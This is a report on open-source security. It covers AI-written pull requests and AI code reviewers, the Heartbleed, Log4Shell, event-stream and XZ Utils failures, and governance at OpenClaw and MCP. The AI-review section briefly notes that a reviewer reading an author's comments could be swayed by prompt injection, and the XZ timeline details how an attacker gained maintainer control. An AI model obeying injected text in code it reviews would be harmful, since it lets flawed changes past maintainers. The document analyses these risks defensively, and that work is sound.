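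A merged change is not necessarily safe. To check the safety of changes, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns, on the code before and after each one. Of the 675 changes in their sample, maintainers had merged 354, closed 219 and left 102 open. Excluding the open changes, the merge rate was 62%, almost the same as Siddiq and colleagues found.

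Semgrep raised at least one new warning for 104 of the 675 changes (15.4%). The most common warnings concerned search patterns that can run long enough to stall the program, followed by ways for an attacker to run commands or reach files outside the intended folder. The breakdown by agent implies that 51 of the merged changes (14%) and 29 of the rejected ones (13%) carried a new warning. Maintainers were therefore about as likely to accept a change with a warning as one without, although some of the warnings were surely false alarms that they were right to ignore.

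Rabbi and colleagues sorted the reasons for rejecting 219 changes into 14 categories, none of which is specifically about creating a new vulnerability. Maintainers gave no explanation for 38.8% of the rejections, and another 12.3% of the changes were closed after a period of inactivity. The most common technical reason was that the change introduced bugs or broke something that other software relied on (10.5%). Explicit distrust of AI-written code accounted for 1.8%.

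The agents in both studies date from late 2024 to summer 2025, and their successors write much better code, so the merge rates and the share of changes with warnings are probably out of date. Maintainers are less likely to have changed how they respond to a long change on a busy day.

### How well AI reviewers do

AI can also review code. Chen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 89 pull requests that contained a known vulnerability and 50 sound ones. They recorded separately whether a reviewer blocked the change and whether it named the right flaw. If an AI reviewer blocks a change over something minor, the author may fix that and leave the vulnerability in place.

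In a test on 31 of the flawed changes, CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, blocked 24 (77%) but named the actual flaw in only 16 (52%). Where the flaw was a missing check, it blocked 9 of 14 and named the flaw in 3. Identifying seven of the flaws required evidence from files outside the change, and CodeRabbit named none of them.

PRGuard, the researchers' own tool, collects related code from the rest of the project before judging a change. Running on the DeepSeek v4-pro model, it blocked 22 of the same 31 changes and named the right flaw in 22. The comparison favours PRGuard because it had already found 12 of the 31 flaws in real projects, running on a different model, GPT-5.5. Of the other 19 flaws, PRGuard and CodeRabbit each named 12.

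PRGuard also reviewed a larger set of 63 flawed changes, which excluded flaws it had discovered itself. It blocked 43 with GPT-5.5 and 49 with DeepSeek. Most of the set was fairly easy, since 37 changes removed a protection in plain view, and PRGuard identified the flaw in all of them. Seven others left out part of a needed protection, and it identified three of those flaws with each model. When the researchers ran the tool twice on 44 changes, its blocking decision differed between runs in up to a quarter of cases.

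Maintainers will stop reading warnings if too many are false alarms. PRGuard wrongly blocked 5 of the 50 sound changes with GPT-5.5 and 4 with DeepSeek. CodeRabbit wrongly blocked none, but it reviewed only six, and a tool that wrongly blocks one sound change in five would still approve all six about a quarter of the time.

A false-alarm rate of 8% produces many false alarms when a project merges hundreds of changes a day. If PRGuard kept its DeepSeek rates on the 519 pull requests that OpenClaw merges each day, and one in a hundred contained a vulnerability, it would correctly block about four a day and wrongly block about 41. The true number of false alarms could be lower, because the sound changes in the test were all security fixes and may have looked more suspicious than everyday work. Even so, a maintainer would need time to sort the real warnings from the false ones.

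Access to the whole project does not solve the problem by itself. Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex agent review seven flawed changes twice each and let it search the full code. It named the flaw in three of the four cases where the evidence was in files the change touched, and in none of the three where the evidence was in similar code elsewhere. Seven handpicked cases can't establish a rate, but they fit the pattern in CodeRabbit's results. CodeQL, an established tool that searches code without a language model, could check 21 of the 31 changes in the main comparison and named none of their flaws.

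An AI reviewer also reads comments and documentation written by the person whose change it is judging. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection could bias their tool's judgement. An agent framework that relies on AI review is therefore exposed to prompt injection in its own development process, much as its users are when they run agents.

### What a review gate can stop

A review gate blocks any change to the code until a person or tool approves it. It is most likely to stop mistakes that are visible in a few lines of a small change, when the reviewer knows the file and is looking for security problems. Even then, one careful reviewer may catch only about half of the flaws, as participants did in Braz and colleagues' study. An AI reviewer can add a second review within minutes, but like human reviewers, it is weak at spotting checks that are absent from the code and flaws whose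 evidence is far from the change.

A review gate is much less likely to stop a change that spreads across many directories or depends on a protection that should exist somewhere else. These studies also mostly concern accidental mistakes. An attacker who knows which flaws reviewers often miss could choose one of those, so review may well catch deliberate sabotage less often.

Some dangerous decisions would pass even a perfect review of the code. By default, OpenClaw runs commands without asking for approval. That default is deliberate, so a reviewer could object only by questioning the decision, which most reviewers are not asked to do.

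Other security risks bypass code review. Users install add-ons that maintainers may not have read. The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 reached users partly through release files that differed from the code in the public repository. A prompt injection can arrive in an email months after reviewers approved the code that processes it.

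## Did overloaded maintainers cause past security failures?

Many people blame overloaded maintainers for four security failures: Heartbleed in 2014, event-stream in 2018, Log4Shell in 2021 and the XZ Utils backdoor in 2024. In the event-stream and XZ Utils cases, attackers gained control because a maintainer wanted help or wanted to stop. It is harder to show that overload caused the programming mistakes behind Heartbleed and Log4Shell, because even careful reviewers miss many flaws.

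### Heartbleed: a reviewed mistake in an underfunded project

In April 2014, a flaw became public in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. The flaw was in its "heartbeat" feature, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory, including passwords and private keys. The flaw exposed an estimated 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020).

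The Heartbleed bug entered OpenSSL through an ordinary merge. According to Schneier's *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, a German graduate student, one of OpenSSL's unpaid volunteers, made the mistake in 2011, and a British consultant approved the change. The flaw was a missing check, a type of error reviewers often overlook. OpenSSL also turned the affected feature on by default, although most websites had no use for it.

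Very few people were doing the work. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking* counted 11 developers, one of whom worked full-time. A CNN report, reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list, said their combined work equalled that of about two full-time workers.

Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL, described the project's finances in an April 2014 post that Zeus News republished. Donations came to about $2,000 a year, and the developers earned most of their OpenSSL income from contracts at $250 an hour. Marquess had signed about $100,000 worth of contracts that nobody had time to carry out, so the project was short of qualified people as well as money. Nearly all the contracts paid for specific results, such as a new feature, rather than for reviewing existing code.

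Marquess did not think this explained Heartbleed. The author of the change had a good record and had helped write the heartbeat standard. Companies and government agencies with huge resources used OpenSSL, and academic researchers had studied its code closely, but about two years passed before anyone reported the flaw. Marquess was more surprised that a few overworked volunteers had not missed such bugs more often than that they had missed this one.

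A rule requiring another reviewer might not have helped, since additional reviewers made little difference in the studies of Chromium OS and GitHub projects. Better testing was more promising. Walden cites work suggesting that fuzzing, which feeds software large amounts of malformed input, could have found a flaw like this if combined with checks on memory use. But OpenSSL had nobody to spare to set up those tests.

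### What changed at OpenSSL afterwards

OpenSSL is the best available example of how a project changed after it received help. OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed* reports that 19 companies pledged almost $4 million to the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a Linux Foundation fund for critical open-source projects. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, and donations paid for two more. By December 2014 the team had grown from two main developers to 15 members.

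The project also introduced formal rules after Heartbleed. Until then it had no policy for handling vulnerabilities, no release plan and almost 1,500 open issues. From July 2014 a core team member had to approve every change. In September the team adopted a security policy that sorts flaws into three levels of severity and sets out how the team responds to each (OpenSSL, 2015). The team met in person for the first time that year and could afterwards reach decisions within a set time, according to Threatpost. Bylaws from February 2017 put a management committee in charge and required two committers to approve each change, at least one of them from the committee.

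Walden estimates that in April 2014 monthly commits rose from about 46 to about 169 and monthly contributors from 7 to about 21. Most of the newcomers did not stay. Of the 554 people who contributed in the following 68 months, 331 made only one commit.

Walden also counted the vulnerabilities that OpenSSL reported in three periods. The severity scores use an older version of the 0-to-10 scale.

| Period | Vulnerabilities | Per year | Average severity |
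|---|---|---|---|
| Before Heartbleed | 64 | 4.0 | 5.63 |
| 2014–2016 | 91 | 30.3 | 5.25 |
| 2017–2019 | 22 | 7.3 | 4.18 |

Only five of the 91 vulnerabilities were in code written after Heartbleed, so the surge in 2014–2016 came mostly from finding old mistakes, not from the new team writing worse code. Walden concludes that a low count may simply mean nobody is looking. The later drop is an improvement, but a smaller one than the table suggests. OpenSSL had reported about seven vulnerabilities a year in the four years before Heartbleed, much the same as in 2017–2019, but the later ones were less severe.

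These figures can't show which reform helped, because money, new members, mandatory review, better tests and worldwide attention all arrived within months of one another. The rule requiring two approvals came too late to explain the clean-up of 2014–2016. Better testing probably helped a lot. Only 16 vulnerability reports recorded how the flaw was found, and in every case it was by fuzzing. OpenSSL's own tests increased from 42 in the version in use at the time of Heartbleed to 152 in the 2018 version.

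Most of the improvements outlasted the initial funding. At the end of 2019, the code was still simpler and more consistent than before Heartbleed, and the project still had 16 committers. Contributors made more than 1,800 commits that year, compared with 469 in 2013. But Matt Caswell, then on the management committee, says in SecurityWeek's *Evolution of OpenSSL Security After Heartbleed* that nearly all the initial funding had ended. Two people were working on the code full-time, not counting staff whose employers assigned them to it.

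In July 2024 OpenSSL replaced its management committee with two equal bodies, a foundation mainly for non-commercial users and a corporation mainly for commercial ones. According to the project's *New Governance Structure and New Projects under the Mission* (2024), each has its own board, and users elect committees to advise both.

Despite this, OpenSSL has continued to ship serious flaws. In September 2026 it fixed about a dozen vulnerabilities at once, according to *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL* (Kovacs, 2026). The worst could send parts of a program's memory to the other side of a connection, as Heartbleed did, although OpenSSL has not said whether an attacker can trigger it. *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (The Hacker News, 2026) lists every release of version 1.0.2 as affected. The first came out in January 2015,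 so the flaw remained through more than 11 years of reviews, audits and automated tests.

The project's need for income also affects who gets the fix. OpenSSL ended free security fixes for version 3.0 on 7 September, 22 days before it published this fix. Only customers who pay for premium support now get fixes for 3.0 and two older versions.

### Log4Shell: a risky feature in a project with a foundation

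Log4j is a library that Java programs use to keep a record, or log, of what happens. In 2013 a member of its community requested, and then wrote, a feature that let Log4j fetch data from other servers while writing a log entry. The Log4j team reviewed and merged the code, according to *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025). As a result, Log4j carried out certain instructions inside the text it was recording. An attacker could type such an instruction into a login form or a chat window, and a server that logged the text would then download and run the attacker's code.

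The Log4j flaw resembles prompt injection, because the software treated text from strangers as instructions. Unlike a language model, Log4j could be fixed by removing that behaviour. The first fix turned the feature off for ordinary log messages, and a later release removed it from those messages entirely.

Log4j belonged to the Apache Software Foundation, where any committer could have vetoed the 2013 change that made the software vulnerable, but none did. In 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that a security review at the time might have exposed the danger, but that the volunteer developers had lacked the resources for one.

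The Log4j team also left the feature in place for eight years. Volkan Yazıcı, one of the maintainers, wrote in December 2021 that they all disliked it but had kept it for compatibility with older versions. More staff might not have changed that decision, since a larger team would have faced the same complaints from users whose programs broke.

A proposal process like Kubernetes's might have done more. If the feature had been off by default at first, as new Kubernetes features are, the flaw would have endangered only users who enabled it.

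Overload is a more likely factor in what happened after the flaw was reported. Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba told Apache about it in November 2021. While the team was preparing a fix, attackers began discussing the flaw in public forums, so Apache released the fix early. The fix was incomplete, and the project had to disclose several more vulnerabilities over the following weeks. A paid security team might have tested the first fix better, although it would have faced the same time pressure.

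### event-stream: control handed to a stranger

The event-stream package was a small JavaScript tool that other software downloaded well over a million times a week from npm, the public package registry. Its author, Dominic Tarr, maintained hundreds of packages, had not used this one for years and received nothing for it. In 2018 a stranger with the username right9ctrl emailed to offer to maintain it, and Tarr handed over the right to publish new versions.

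In September right9ctrl released a version of event-stream that relied on a little-known package. That package was harmless until October, when an update added code to steal bitcoin from users of the Copay wallet program. Anyone who read event-stream's own code would have seen only one added line naming the other package. The theft code stayed in circulation until late November, when a programmer investigating an odd warning message found it.

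Tarr decided alone, with no rule to follow, to give someone access, and that decision went wrong. "Overload" only partly describes his situation. He had lost interest in a package that others still depended on, and extra reviewers or a one-year grant would not have restored that interest.

A rule for handing over packages could have changed the outcome. Tarr could have marked the package as abandoned and left users to choose a replacement, or npm could have told them about the new publisher. But most volunteers are honest, and in those cases either step would inconvenience many people for no benefit.

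### XZ Utils: two years of patient help

XZ Utils compresses data, and most versions of the Linux operating system include it. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009, largely alone. Between 2021 and 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, gradually took over the project and then hid a backdoor in it. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in.

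The dates below come mainly from *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025), a study of 1,020 commits and 307 mailing-list messages, and from Hamer and colleagues. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) adds details about the project's testing service.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Tan sends a first patch, a settings file for code editors. |
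| Early 2022 | Collin accepts the first of Tan's work. Tan has also begun to review other people's changes. |
| April–June 2022 | Accounts that seem to exist only for this purpose complain about slow releases and press Collin to add a maintainer. Collin replies that XZ Utils is an unpaid hobby and that Tan will probably have a bigger role. |
| 12–13 December 2022 | Tan creates the project's new home on GitHub, becomes its default contact and publishes a release. |
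| 11 January 2023 | Tan begins announcing releases on the mailing list. |
| March 2023 | Collin approves Tan as the main contact for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. |
| June–July 2023 | An account named Hans Jansen contributes a feature that the backdoor later needs. Tan has OSS-Fuzz switch it off during tests. |
| 19 January 2024 | Tan moves the project's website to GitHub. |
| 24 February 2024 | Tan publishes version 5.6.0, which contains the backdoor. Collin is taking a break from the internet. |
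| 9 March 2024 | Tan publishes version 5.6.1, which fixes errors that the backdoor had caused. |
| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, traces unusually heavy processor use during logins to XZ Utils and alerts two Linux distributors. |

Przymus and Durieux date Tan's first release to December 2022, whereas *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) dates the first release under Tan's control to March 2023. Either way, Tan could publish releases for at least about 11 months before using that power for the attack.

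Several decisions went wrong, and Collin made or accepted nearly all of them. Each looked reasonable because the project had been stagnant and Tan was willing to do dull work. Most of the lines Tan contributed were documentation and translations, which attract little scrutiny. Tan also answered users' questions and ran the announcements. Przymus and Durieux found only eight malicious commits in the whole period.

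Collin kept working. Between January 2022 and June 2024, according to Welsh and colleagues, Collin's commits changed files 1,973 times and Tan's 697 times, although the period includes three months of clean-up after the attack. Tan mostly took over authority, including ownership of the GitHub organisation, the release process and the addresses where people sent reports.

This authority carried over to other projects. When Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to switch off part of its testing, an automatic check labelled the request "ready to merge" because Tan was a listed contact for XZ Utils and had contributed there before. Google's staff quickly approved it. They had no obvious reason to refuse, since each project decides which parts of its code the service tests.

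Lins and colleagues considered which rules might have stopped the attack, but they call their answers speculative. Requiring a second person to approve each change would have made it harder for Tan to add code alone, but Collin was the only other maintainer, and Tan's helpers could have created another trusted account. Second approval would also have missed part of the backdoor, because Tan left the file that activated it out of the public repository and put it only in the release archive, which Linux distributors download. Requiring an automated system to build each archive from the public code would have addressed this more directly.

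Checking the identity of new maintainers might have deterred Tan. Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, already expects its package maintainers to meet in person and show proof of identity. But identity papers can be stolen or borrowed, and some developers of privacy software have good reasons to stay anonymous. Lins and colleagues also favour paying maintainers, partly because well-paid maintainers are less likely to hand sensitive tasks to people they cannot fully trust and cost more to bribe.

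In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which houses many JavaScript projects, reported that it had turned away a similar approach. A series of emails had urged it to fix unspecified critical vulnerabilities in a popular project and to make the sender a maintainer, though the sender had done little for the project before. Nobody has shown that these emails came from an attacker. Refusing was also easier for a foundation council than for one tired maintainer, because the council could point to its policy and did not need the extra help.

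### How much work maintainers have

Like these four projects, many open-source projects depend on volunteers. Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of business customers, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in 2024. About 60% described themselves as unpaid hobbyists, and a similar share had quit a project or considered quitting. Respondents spent 11% of their maintenance time on security, up from 4% in 2021.

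Paid maintainers in the survey were also considerably more likely to follow recommended security practices. Tidelift had a commercial interest in this finding, and its contracts required some of those practices, so the difference does not show how money alone would change what unpaid maintainers do. People who feel overworked may also be more likely to answer such a survey.

Giving maintainers more time for a project does not guarantee more time for security. In a 2020 survey of nearly 1,200 open-source contributors by the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers, respondents spent less than 3% of their contribution time on security and had little wish to spend more. Many volunteers want to build things, so a grant for general maintenance may leave security work undone unless it specifically covers that work, as OpenSSL's contracts show.

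Both surveys predate most of the recent growth in AI-written reports and code, which has probably increased maintainers' workload. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in early 2026 because so many were worthless.

Security standards offer maintainers little help. Hamer and colleagues compared the attacks on Log4j, XZ Utils and the software company SolarWinds with ten security frameworks, which together recommend 73 tasks to organisations. None of the ten recommends supporting the open-source projects an organisation depends on, for example by paying their developers, so a company could follow every recommendation and still rely on unpaid volunteers.

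### Cause, opening or background?

Overload caused a failure if the failure probably would not have happened with more maintainers. It gave an attacker an opening if the attacker exploited it to get in. Otherwise it was background, true of the project but not important to the outcome.

The evidence that overload gave attackers an opening is strongest in XZ Utils. The attacker's helpers complained about problems that a lone volunteer could not fix, and Collin's replies show that he felt the pressure. With three active maintainers, the complaints would have had less force and Tan would have had less to offer. In event-stream, the opening was that one person wanted to be rid of a package. The two cases are similar enough to suggest that projects in need of help generally have little reason to question whoever offers it.

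Overload probably better explains why Heartbleed went unnoticed for so long than why it was introduced. OpenSSL's new team found dozens of old vulnerabilities within three years, so a larger team could well have found this one sooner. It is much less certain that a rested reviewer would have stopped it in 2011. Overload played only a minor part in the decision to accept and keep the feature behind Log4Shell, though it may have hindered a security review.

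Well-staffed organisations fail in the same ways. In February 2014, weeks before Heartbleed became public, Apple fixed a flaw in which one duplicated line made its devices skip part of the check on a website's identity. Paid engineers at Google approved changes to Chromium OS that contained hundreds of security flaws. Funding did not keep out patient attackers either. Hamer and colleagues describe how intruders entered SolarWinds' systems by September 2019 and hid malicious code in its network-management software from February 2020. The security company FireEye discovered the attack about ten months later, in December. By comparison, Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor 33 days after its release, though partly by luck.

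Four famous failures are also a biased sample. Many overloaded projects never suffer a known attack, and nobody has compared their security records with those of similar projects that have enough staff. If 60% of important projects depended on unpaid maintainers, as in Tidelift's survey, then four projects picked at random would all depend on them about 13% of the time. That would be unusual, but it doesn't prove that unpaid work causes security failures.

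XZ Utils and event-stream had so few people offering to help that one persistent volunteer stood out and gained control. OpenClaw has more than 2,000 contributors, so no single newcomer is likely to seem indispensable, but its maintainers are overloaded in a different way because they lack the time to examine what people submit. XZ Utils received eight malicious commits, and at its recent rate of 519 pull requests a day, OpenClaw merges that many changes in about 22 minutes.

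## Who has the final say in today's agent projects?

Lasse Collin could give a stranger control of XZ Utils because nobody else had a say. Agent projects involve far more people and money, but one or two people or a company still tend to have the final say. At OpenClaw, the founder, Steinberger, decides. Two lead maintainers decide at MCP, the standard many agents use to connect to outside tools. LangChain is controlled by the company of the same name that develops it.

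Many agent frameworks use the official code libraries of MCP, which is not itself a framework, so a flaw in one library can affect every framework that uses it. By December 2025 the libraries had more than 97 million downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. Most of MCP's maintainers look after one area, such as the library for one programming language. A small group of core maintainers oversees the whole project, and the lead maintainers can overrule any other maintainer.

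| | OpenClaw | MCP | A company's own framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can merge changes? | Maintainers (45 people were on the access roster in May 2026) | Maintainers in their own areas, core and lead maintainers everywhere | People whom the company authorises |
| Who can veto? | Steinberger makes the final call; no veto rule in the foundation's announcement | Core maintainers by majority vote, or a lead maintainer alone | The company |
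| Who handles vulnerability reports? | Maintainers, with help from partner companies; no head of security in the announcement | Maintainers of the affected code | The company |
| Where does the project record decisions? | In pull requests and a list of changes; no wider rule in the announcement | In written proposals and on a chat server | Wherever the company chooses |
| How does a maintainer lose the role? | No rule in the announcement | Core maintainers remove maintainers, and leads remove core maintainers; no procedure for removing a lead | The company withdraws access |

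### OpenClaw: a founder and a foundation

Before the foundation existed, OpenClaw's guide for contributors listed Steinberger as "Benevolent Dictator", a half-joking open-source term for a founder who has the final say. The other maintainers were each responsible for an area, such as the Telegram connection or memory. One covered both security and the iPhone app.

OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenClaw would live in a foundation that OpenAI would continue to support (Mijares Torres, *Why OpenAI just bet on OpenClaw by hiring its developer, Peter Steinberger*, 2026). Steinberger wrote that OpenAI had made strong commitments to allow time for the project and was already sponsoring it (MacStories, *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*).

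The OpenClaw Foundation, a US non-profit with 501(c)(3) status, the tax category for charities, followed in July. OpenClaw's announcement lists ten paid staff, six of them engineers, and describes the foundation's job as good governance, stable funding and paying the software's maintainers. According to the announcement, Steinberger "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones".

The announcement leaves out much of what Apache, Kubernetes and Python have in writing. It doesn't list the board members or describe any elections or procedure for overruling or replacing Steinberger. It also doesn't specify who controls the project's GitHub organisation, name and release accounts. Jia Tan gained this kind of control at XZ Utils. The board of a US non-profit is normally legally responsible for its money and staff, so OpenClaw's board could presumably refuse to fund something Steinberger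 wanted, but it is unclear whether it could stop a merge.

Several third-party websites describe an elected council or elected maintainers at OpenClaw. The only councils in the foundation's announcement are groups the foundation convenes to work on agent identity, agent profiles, testing and business use. Nothing in the announcement suggests that they are elected or have power over the code.

More people can merge changes than can settle a dispute. OpenClaw (2026) counted 45 people on its access roster on 25 May 2026, of whom 32 were active that day (21 core staff and 11 community members). GitHub's interviews with the maintainers show that they joined the roster in different ways. Vincent Koc, now the foundation's chief architect, took up security work to get Steinberger's attention after other attempts failed. That worked out well for the project, but another volunteer couldn't learn the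 requirements from his story.

Anyone can find out what OpenClaw's maintainers changed and when, but it is harder to find out why. The project's onboarding guide for maintainers points to a file covering priorities and what not to merge, and to a list of changes that maintainers update with every merge. Much of the discussion, however, happens in chat, and the maintainers' Discord channels carried 681 messages on 25 May alone. A user who wants to know who chose a risky default, and what the objections were, may not find the answer in the code's history.

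Someone who privately reports a flaw in OpenClaw, such as the crafted link that exposed users' access tokens, now reaches a larger team than in early 2026. An earlier version of the project's security policy put one person, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the outside security firm Dvuln, in charge of "Security & Trust". The project then had no budget to pay people who reported flaws. By July, according to the foundation's announcement, the Chinese technology company Tencent had added full-time maintainers for security, stability and the ClawHub marketplace, and OpenAI had contributed its Codex Security tool. However, none of the foundation's ten staff has a security title in the announcement, so it is unclear who is responsible if a flaw goes unfixed.

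OpenClaw could change an unsafe default much faster than other projects could. If Steinberger decided that agents should ask before running commands, the next release could include the change. Python took months over a similar decision. This speed is the best argument for leaving one person in charge, particularly in a product whose parts affect one another so much. But a founder can loosen a default just as quickly, and users have no formal way to appeal.

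### MCP: written proposals and two people who can overrule them

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and at first ran it. In July 2025 the project adopted a formal governance model and introduced written proposals in the style of Python's (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In December Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, but the maintainers and their rules stayed the same. At a public discussion in April 2026, lead maintainer David Soria Parra said that "little has actually changed" in the project's governance (Agentic AI Foundation, *MCP Maintainer Roundtable*, 2026).

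Contributors to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gain authority in steps. Under the project's list of roles, a contributor needs two to three months of active work to become a member. Members sort reports and proposed changes but cannot merge changes. A member needs at least six more months to become a maintainer with merge rights. Exceptions need the core maintainers' approval and a written reason. Core maintainers have administrative access to all of the code, but they must submit their changes as pull requests like everyone else.

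The Model Context Protocol's governance rules currently list six core maintainers and two lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky. Core maintainers can vote by majority to veto a maintainer's decision, and they appoint and remove maintainers. A lead maintainer can veto any decision and act alone where core maintainers would need several approvals. Leads also appoint and remove core maintainers, and are expected to explain their reasoning in public.

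A significant change to the standard goes through a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* set out the steps:

1. The author takes the idea to the working group for that area, which has to agree to sponsor it.
2. The author builds a working prototype. A design on paper is not enough.
3. The core maintainers accept the proposal, reject it or return it with comments at one of their fortnightly meetings.
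4. The sponsor records the result on the public pull request.
5. The author finishes the text and a working example. If the proposal changes how programs behave, it also needs a test that checks whether they follow the new rule.

Every proposal must state its security implications, even if there are none, and record any objections, so a developer can read years later why the project chose one design over another. The procedure covers changes to how MCP handles authorisation, for instance, so a proposal to change an unsafe default in the standard would normally go through it.

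Most security fixes go through ordinary pull requests rather than proposals, and the maintainers of the affected library decide on them. The quality of the proposals is therefore little evidence of how carefully anyone reviews a login check in one of the libraries.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each repository's maintainers handle its security reports, and there is no equivalent of Kubernetes' Security Response Committee. According to MCP's security page, researchers should report a flaw privately to the repository that contains it. The maintainers must then check whether other official libraries have the same flaw, because many of them work in similar ways. If others do, the maintainers of each affected library try to publish their fixes together. Reports therefore reach people who know the code, but a report to an understaffed library could delay fixes in the others. A separate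 security group helps people who have already filed a report and can't reach the right maintainer, according to MCP's description of the group's duties.

Under a stricter rule for emergencies, maintainers who learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw must immediately tell a core or lead maintainer, who then works with the Linux Foundation's steward under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. So MCP has already assigned a job that the Act will make compulsory for stewards.

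The leads hold their role for life, and nobody can easily remove them. A general clause allows the project to revoke a role for misconduct or long inactivity, but it doesn't specify who could apply it to a lead. Core maintainers can start a succession if a lead becomes unable to serve and cannot give notice, a rule better suited to illness than to bad judgement. If one lead leaves, the other chooses the replacement.

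Only leads can propose changes to MCP's governance rules. Two thirds of the core maintainers must then approve, followed by LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that houses MCP. If the leads vote too, as they do when the group chooses release managers, an amendment needs six of eight votes. The core maintainers can therefore block a change, although leads can remove the people who would block it.

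Soria Parra (2025), in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, rejected choosing new leads by open election because a vote could be slow and disruptive during a transition. Python's experience partly supports this concern, since its developers had to debate several governance models after van Rossum stepped down. But they had that debate only once, and the elections since then have been routine. An election in calm times would avoid most of the disruption that worries Soria Parra.

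### Frameworks that one company runs

In a company-run project such as LangChain, the company owns the code repository. It decides who may merge code, and it can overrule any engineer or revoke anyone's access. The public can usually see the resulting code, but the company doesn't have to publish the reasons for its decisions. Outsiders who disagree can complain or fork the project.

In MCP's early period, Anthropic maintained the reference servers, sample programs that show developers how the standard works. It also decided which code deserved protection, who would examine vulnerability reports and how much to pay for them. Anthropic's *Security Policy* directed reports of flaws in the company's MCP libraries to its own vulnerability programme. Anthropic paid bounties for flaws in the libraries but not in the samples, which it did not consider ready for real use.

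Company control can be good for security. A company can order its engineers to spend a month on access control, whereas volunteers have shown little interest in doing more security work. Reporters know whom to blame if nothing happens. If a company builds a product on its own framework and sells it in the EU, it is also likely to have a manufacturer's heavier duties under the Cyber Resilience Act.

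The same managers also have products to sell and deadlines to meet. If a confirmation prompt makes the agent look slow in demonstrations, the people who want to remove it may outrank those who want to keep it. Outsiders would see the change but not the internal debate. Paid engineers also miss flaws, as they did in Chromium OS.

Some companies have given up this control. In December 2025, the payments company Block gave the Agentic AI Foundation goose, its agent framework that runs mainly on the user's own machine, and Anthropic gave it MCP at the same time (Linux Foundation, 2025). One likely reason is that rivals hesitate to build on a standard that a competitor can change at will. In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic worked together on an extension for showing interactive pages inside a chat. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, credits MCP's move to the foundation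 with making that possible. But Nalley chairs the foundation's board, and OpenAI supported MCP before the move, so the foundation may deserve only some of the credit.

### What donors and employers can influence

Giving a project to a foundation does not change who employs the people in charge. Steinberger leads Claw Labs, a team at OpenAI that works on improvements shared with OpenClaw. Soria Parra and Delimarsky both work at Anthropic. The Model Context Protocol project announced in April 2026 that Delimarsky had been promoted to lead maintainer. Both companies sell models that agents use.

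OpenAI has influence over OpenClaw because it is a major donor to the foundation, pays Steinberger's salary and gives the project free use of its models. If OpenClaw's maintainers had to update their advice on which models best resist prompt injection, honest advice might favour a competitor of OpenAI. There is no sign that OpenAI has interfered with such a decision, but outsiders would struggle to tell, because OpenClaw's announcement includes no rule on conflicts of interest.

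Donated labour has a subtler effect. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, has a team working on OpenClaw that includes a core maintainer. *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (Watt, 2026) lists governance, runtime security and readiness for business use among the company's aims. These are reasonable, and home users will benefit from some of the work. But a business can hire somebody to configure an agent, while a home user who doesn't recognise a risky setting needs a safe default, and no donor in the announcement represents home users in particular.

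Red Hat also calls itself a "founding member" of the foundation. OpenClaw's announcement describes partners and donors but no membership scheme, so it is unclear whether members get a vote.

OpenClaw's announcement mentions a direct line for sharing vulnerabilities with Tencent's internal security team. This gives OpenClaw more reports if Tencent shares what it finds, but if information also flows the other way, Tencent learns about flaws before ordinary users can fix them. Kubernetes publishes the conditions under which companies get early notice, but OpenClaw's announcement doesn't include any.

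The Agentic AI Foundation ties board representation to membership fees, which it publishes. Each Platinum member gets a guaranteed board seat for $350,000, or $370,000 if it does not already belong to the Linux Foundation. All eight Platinum places have been sold, to Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gold members pay $200,000 or $220,000 and elect a representative to a shared seat. Silver members pay from $5,000 for small companies to $95,000 for the largest, and can join working groups. Universities and non-profits can join free but have no vote.

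The board, chaired by Nalley of Amazon Web Services, controls the budget, member recruitment and the admission of new projects. It also appointed a Technical Committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, to examine projects that want to join. The same eight companies therefore have a lot of influence over which projects get the foundation's support.

### How the foundations answer

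The OpenClaw Foundation describes itself as the "Switzerland of AI", open to every model and every laboratory. It supports this claim mainly with OpenAI's commitment to keep the project independent and a list of partners that includes OpenAI's competitors. Having many donors does make it easier to refuse one. The largest donor is the University of Michigan, not OpenAI, and the foundation works daily with more than 30 organisations. OpenAI's commitment would be more convincing if its terms were stated, such as what happens if Steinberger leaves OpenAI or OpenAI stops paying.

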